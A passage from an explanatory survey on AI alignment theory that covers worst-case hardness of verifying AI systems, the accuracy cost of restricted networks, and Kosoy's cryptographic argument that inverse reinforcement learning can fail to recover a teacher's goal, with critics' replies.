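But a developer doesn't have to decide every case. A verifier can return "unknown", and the developer can refuse to run any system or modification that lacks a proof. This gives up completeness, one of the theorem's three requirements, and means rejecting some safe systems. Gumbau Mezquita discusses code that carries its own proof, but argues that a fully general system could not accept the limits such methods impose. Whether AGI can be certified then depends partly on whether a system that accepts only proven modifications still counts as AGI.

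Designers can also make verification easier from the start, as Kaulen's training method tries to do. The competition also includes Two-Level Lattice networks, which have their own fast verification algorithms. Yao lists limiting a system's expressive power as one of three ways forward. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that the hardness results are worst-case and that people may be able to verify restricted systems, but doubts that this will lead to guarantees for open-ended use. He cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues, also worst-case, that verifying even simple properties of one type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. There is clearer evidence that restricting a system makes it less accurate: Kaulen's most accurate CIFAR-10 network gets 85%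 of images right, while ordinary classifiers exceed 95%.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

A designer might try to avoid a gameable reward by having the system infer the goal from what people do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In *IRL is hard*, a post on an AI safety forum, Vanessa Kosoy describes an environment where a student cannot efficiently learn even one bit about a teacher's goal if public-key encryption is secure.

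A simplified game shows the main idea. The teacher's goal is a bit g, which a "gamemaster" also knows. The student watches but does not see the rewards.

1. The teacher picks a random bit r, encrypts it with the gamemaster's public key and posts the result.
2. The teacher announces g + r, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.
3. The gamemaster decrypts r and rewards the teacher if the announcement is correct.

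The announcement is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the goal g is. To recover g, the student needs r, which it can get only by breaking the encryption. A student with unlimited computing time could do this after a single round, but an efficient student learns nothing useful even from a million rounds, so it can only guess when it takes over the teacher's role.

In this version, the teacher could always choose r = 0 without losing any reward, and the announcements would then reveal the goal. Kosoy's full game prevents this with an adversary that tries to lower the teacher's reward and can exploit any pattern in the teacher's choices, so the teacher's best strategy is essentially unique and has to look random. The full game also uses two pairs of keys and more messages per round. The teacher, the environment and the reward can all be computed in polynomial time, but no efficient student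 does significantly better than one that ignores the teacher.

The environment is clearly artificial, as readers pointed out in the comments. One said it was unsurprising that an environment designed to thwart the learner can prevent learning, and that the student could ask for the missing bit by giving up one round's reward. Another argued that computational complexity stops people in practice only when someone intends it to, as in cryptography.

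Kosoy replied that one would want to infer people's preferences from behaviour because people cannot state them precisely enough. She also pointed to a result by Impagliazzo and Levin that if cryptography is possible, NP-complete problems are hard on some almost uniform distributions, so hard cases need not be exotic. She called her example "maximally bad" but not exceptional, and expected that in a typical complex environment, IRL would recover only part of what matters about a goal. That expectation is a guess, because her proof only rules out a method that works in every efficiently computable environment, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour hides people's goals in this way.

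The result still holds if the student and teacher take turns in control, as long as the environment can detect whose turn it is. If they can swap undetected, the proof fails. Kosoy suggests that the student could then switch at random between acting as if g were 0, acting as if g were 1, handing control to the teacher and following its best guess so far. It might learn the goal by comparing how the environment responds, but she only sketches this method and does not prove that it works. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists as open the more basic question of whether IRL or training on human feedback would arrive at a good enough reward even if it ran forever.
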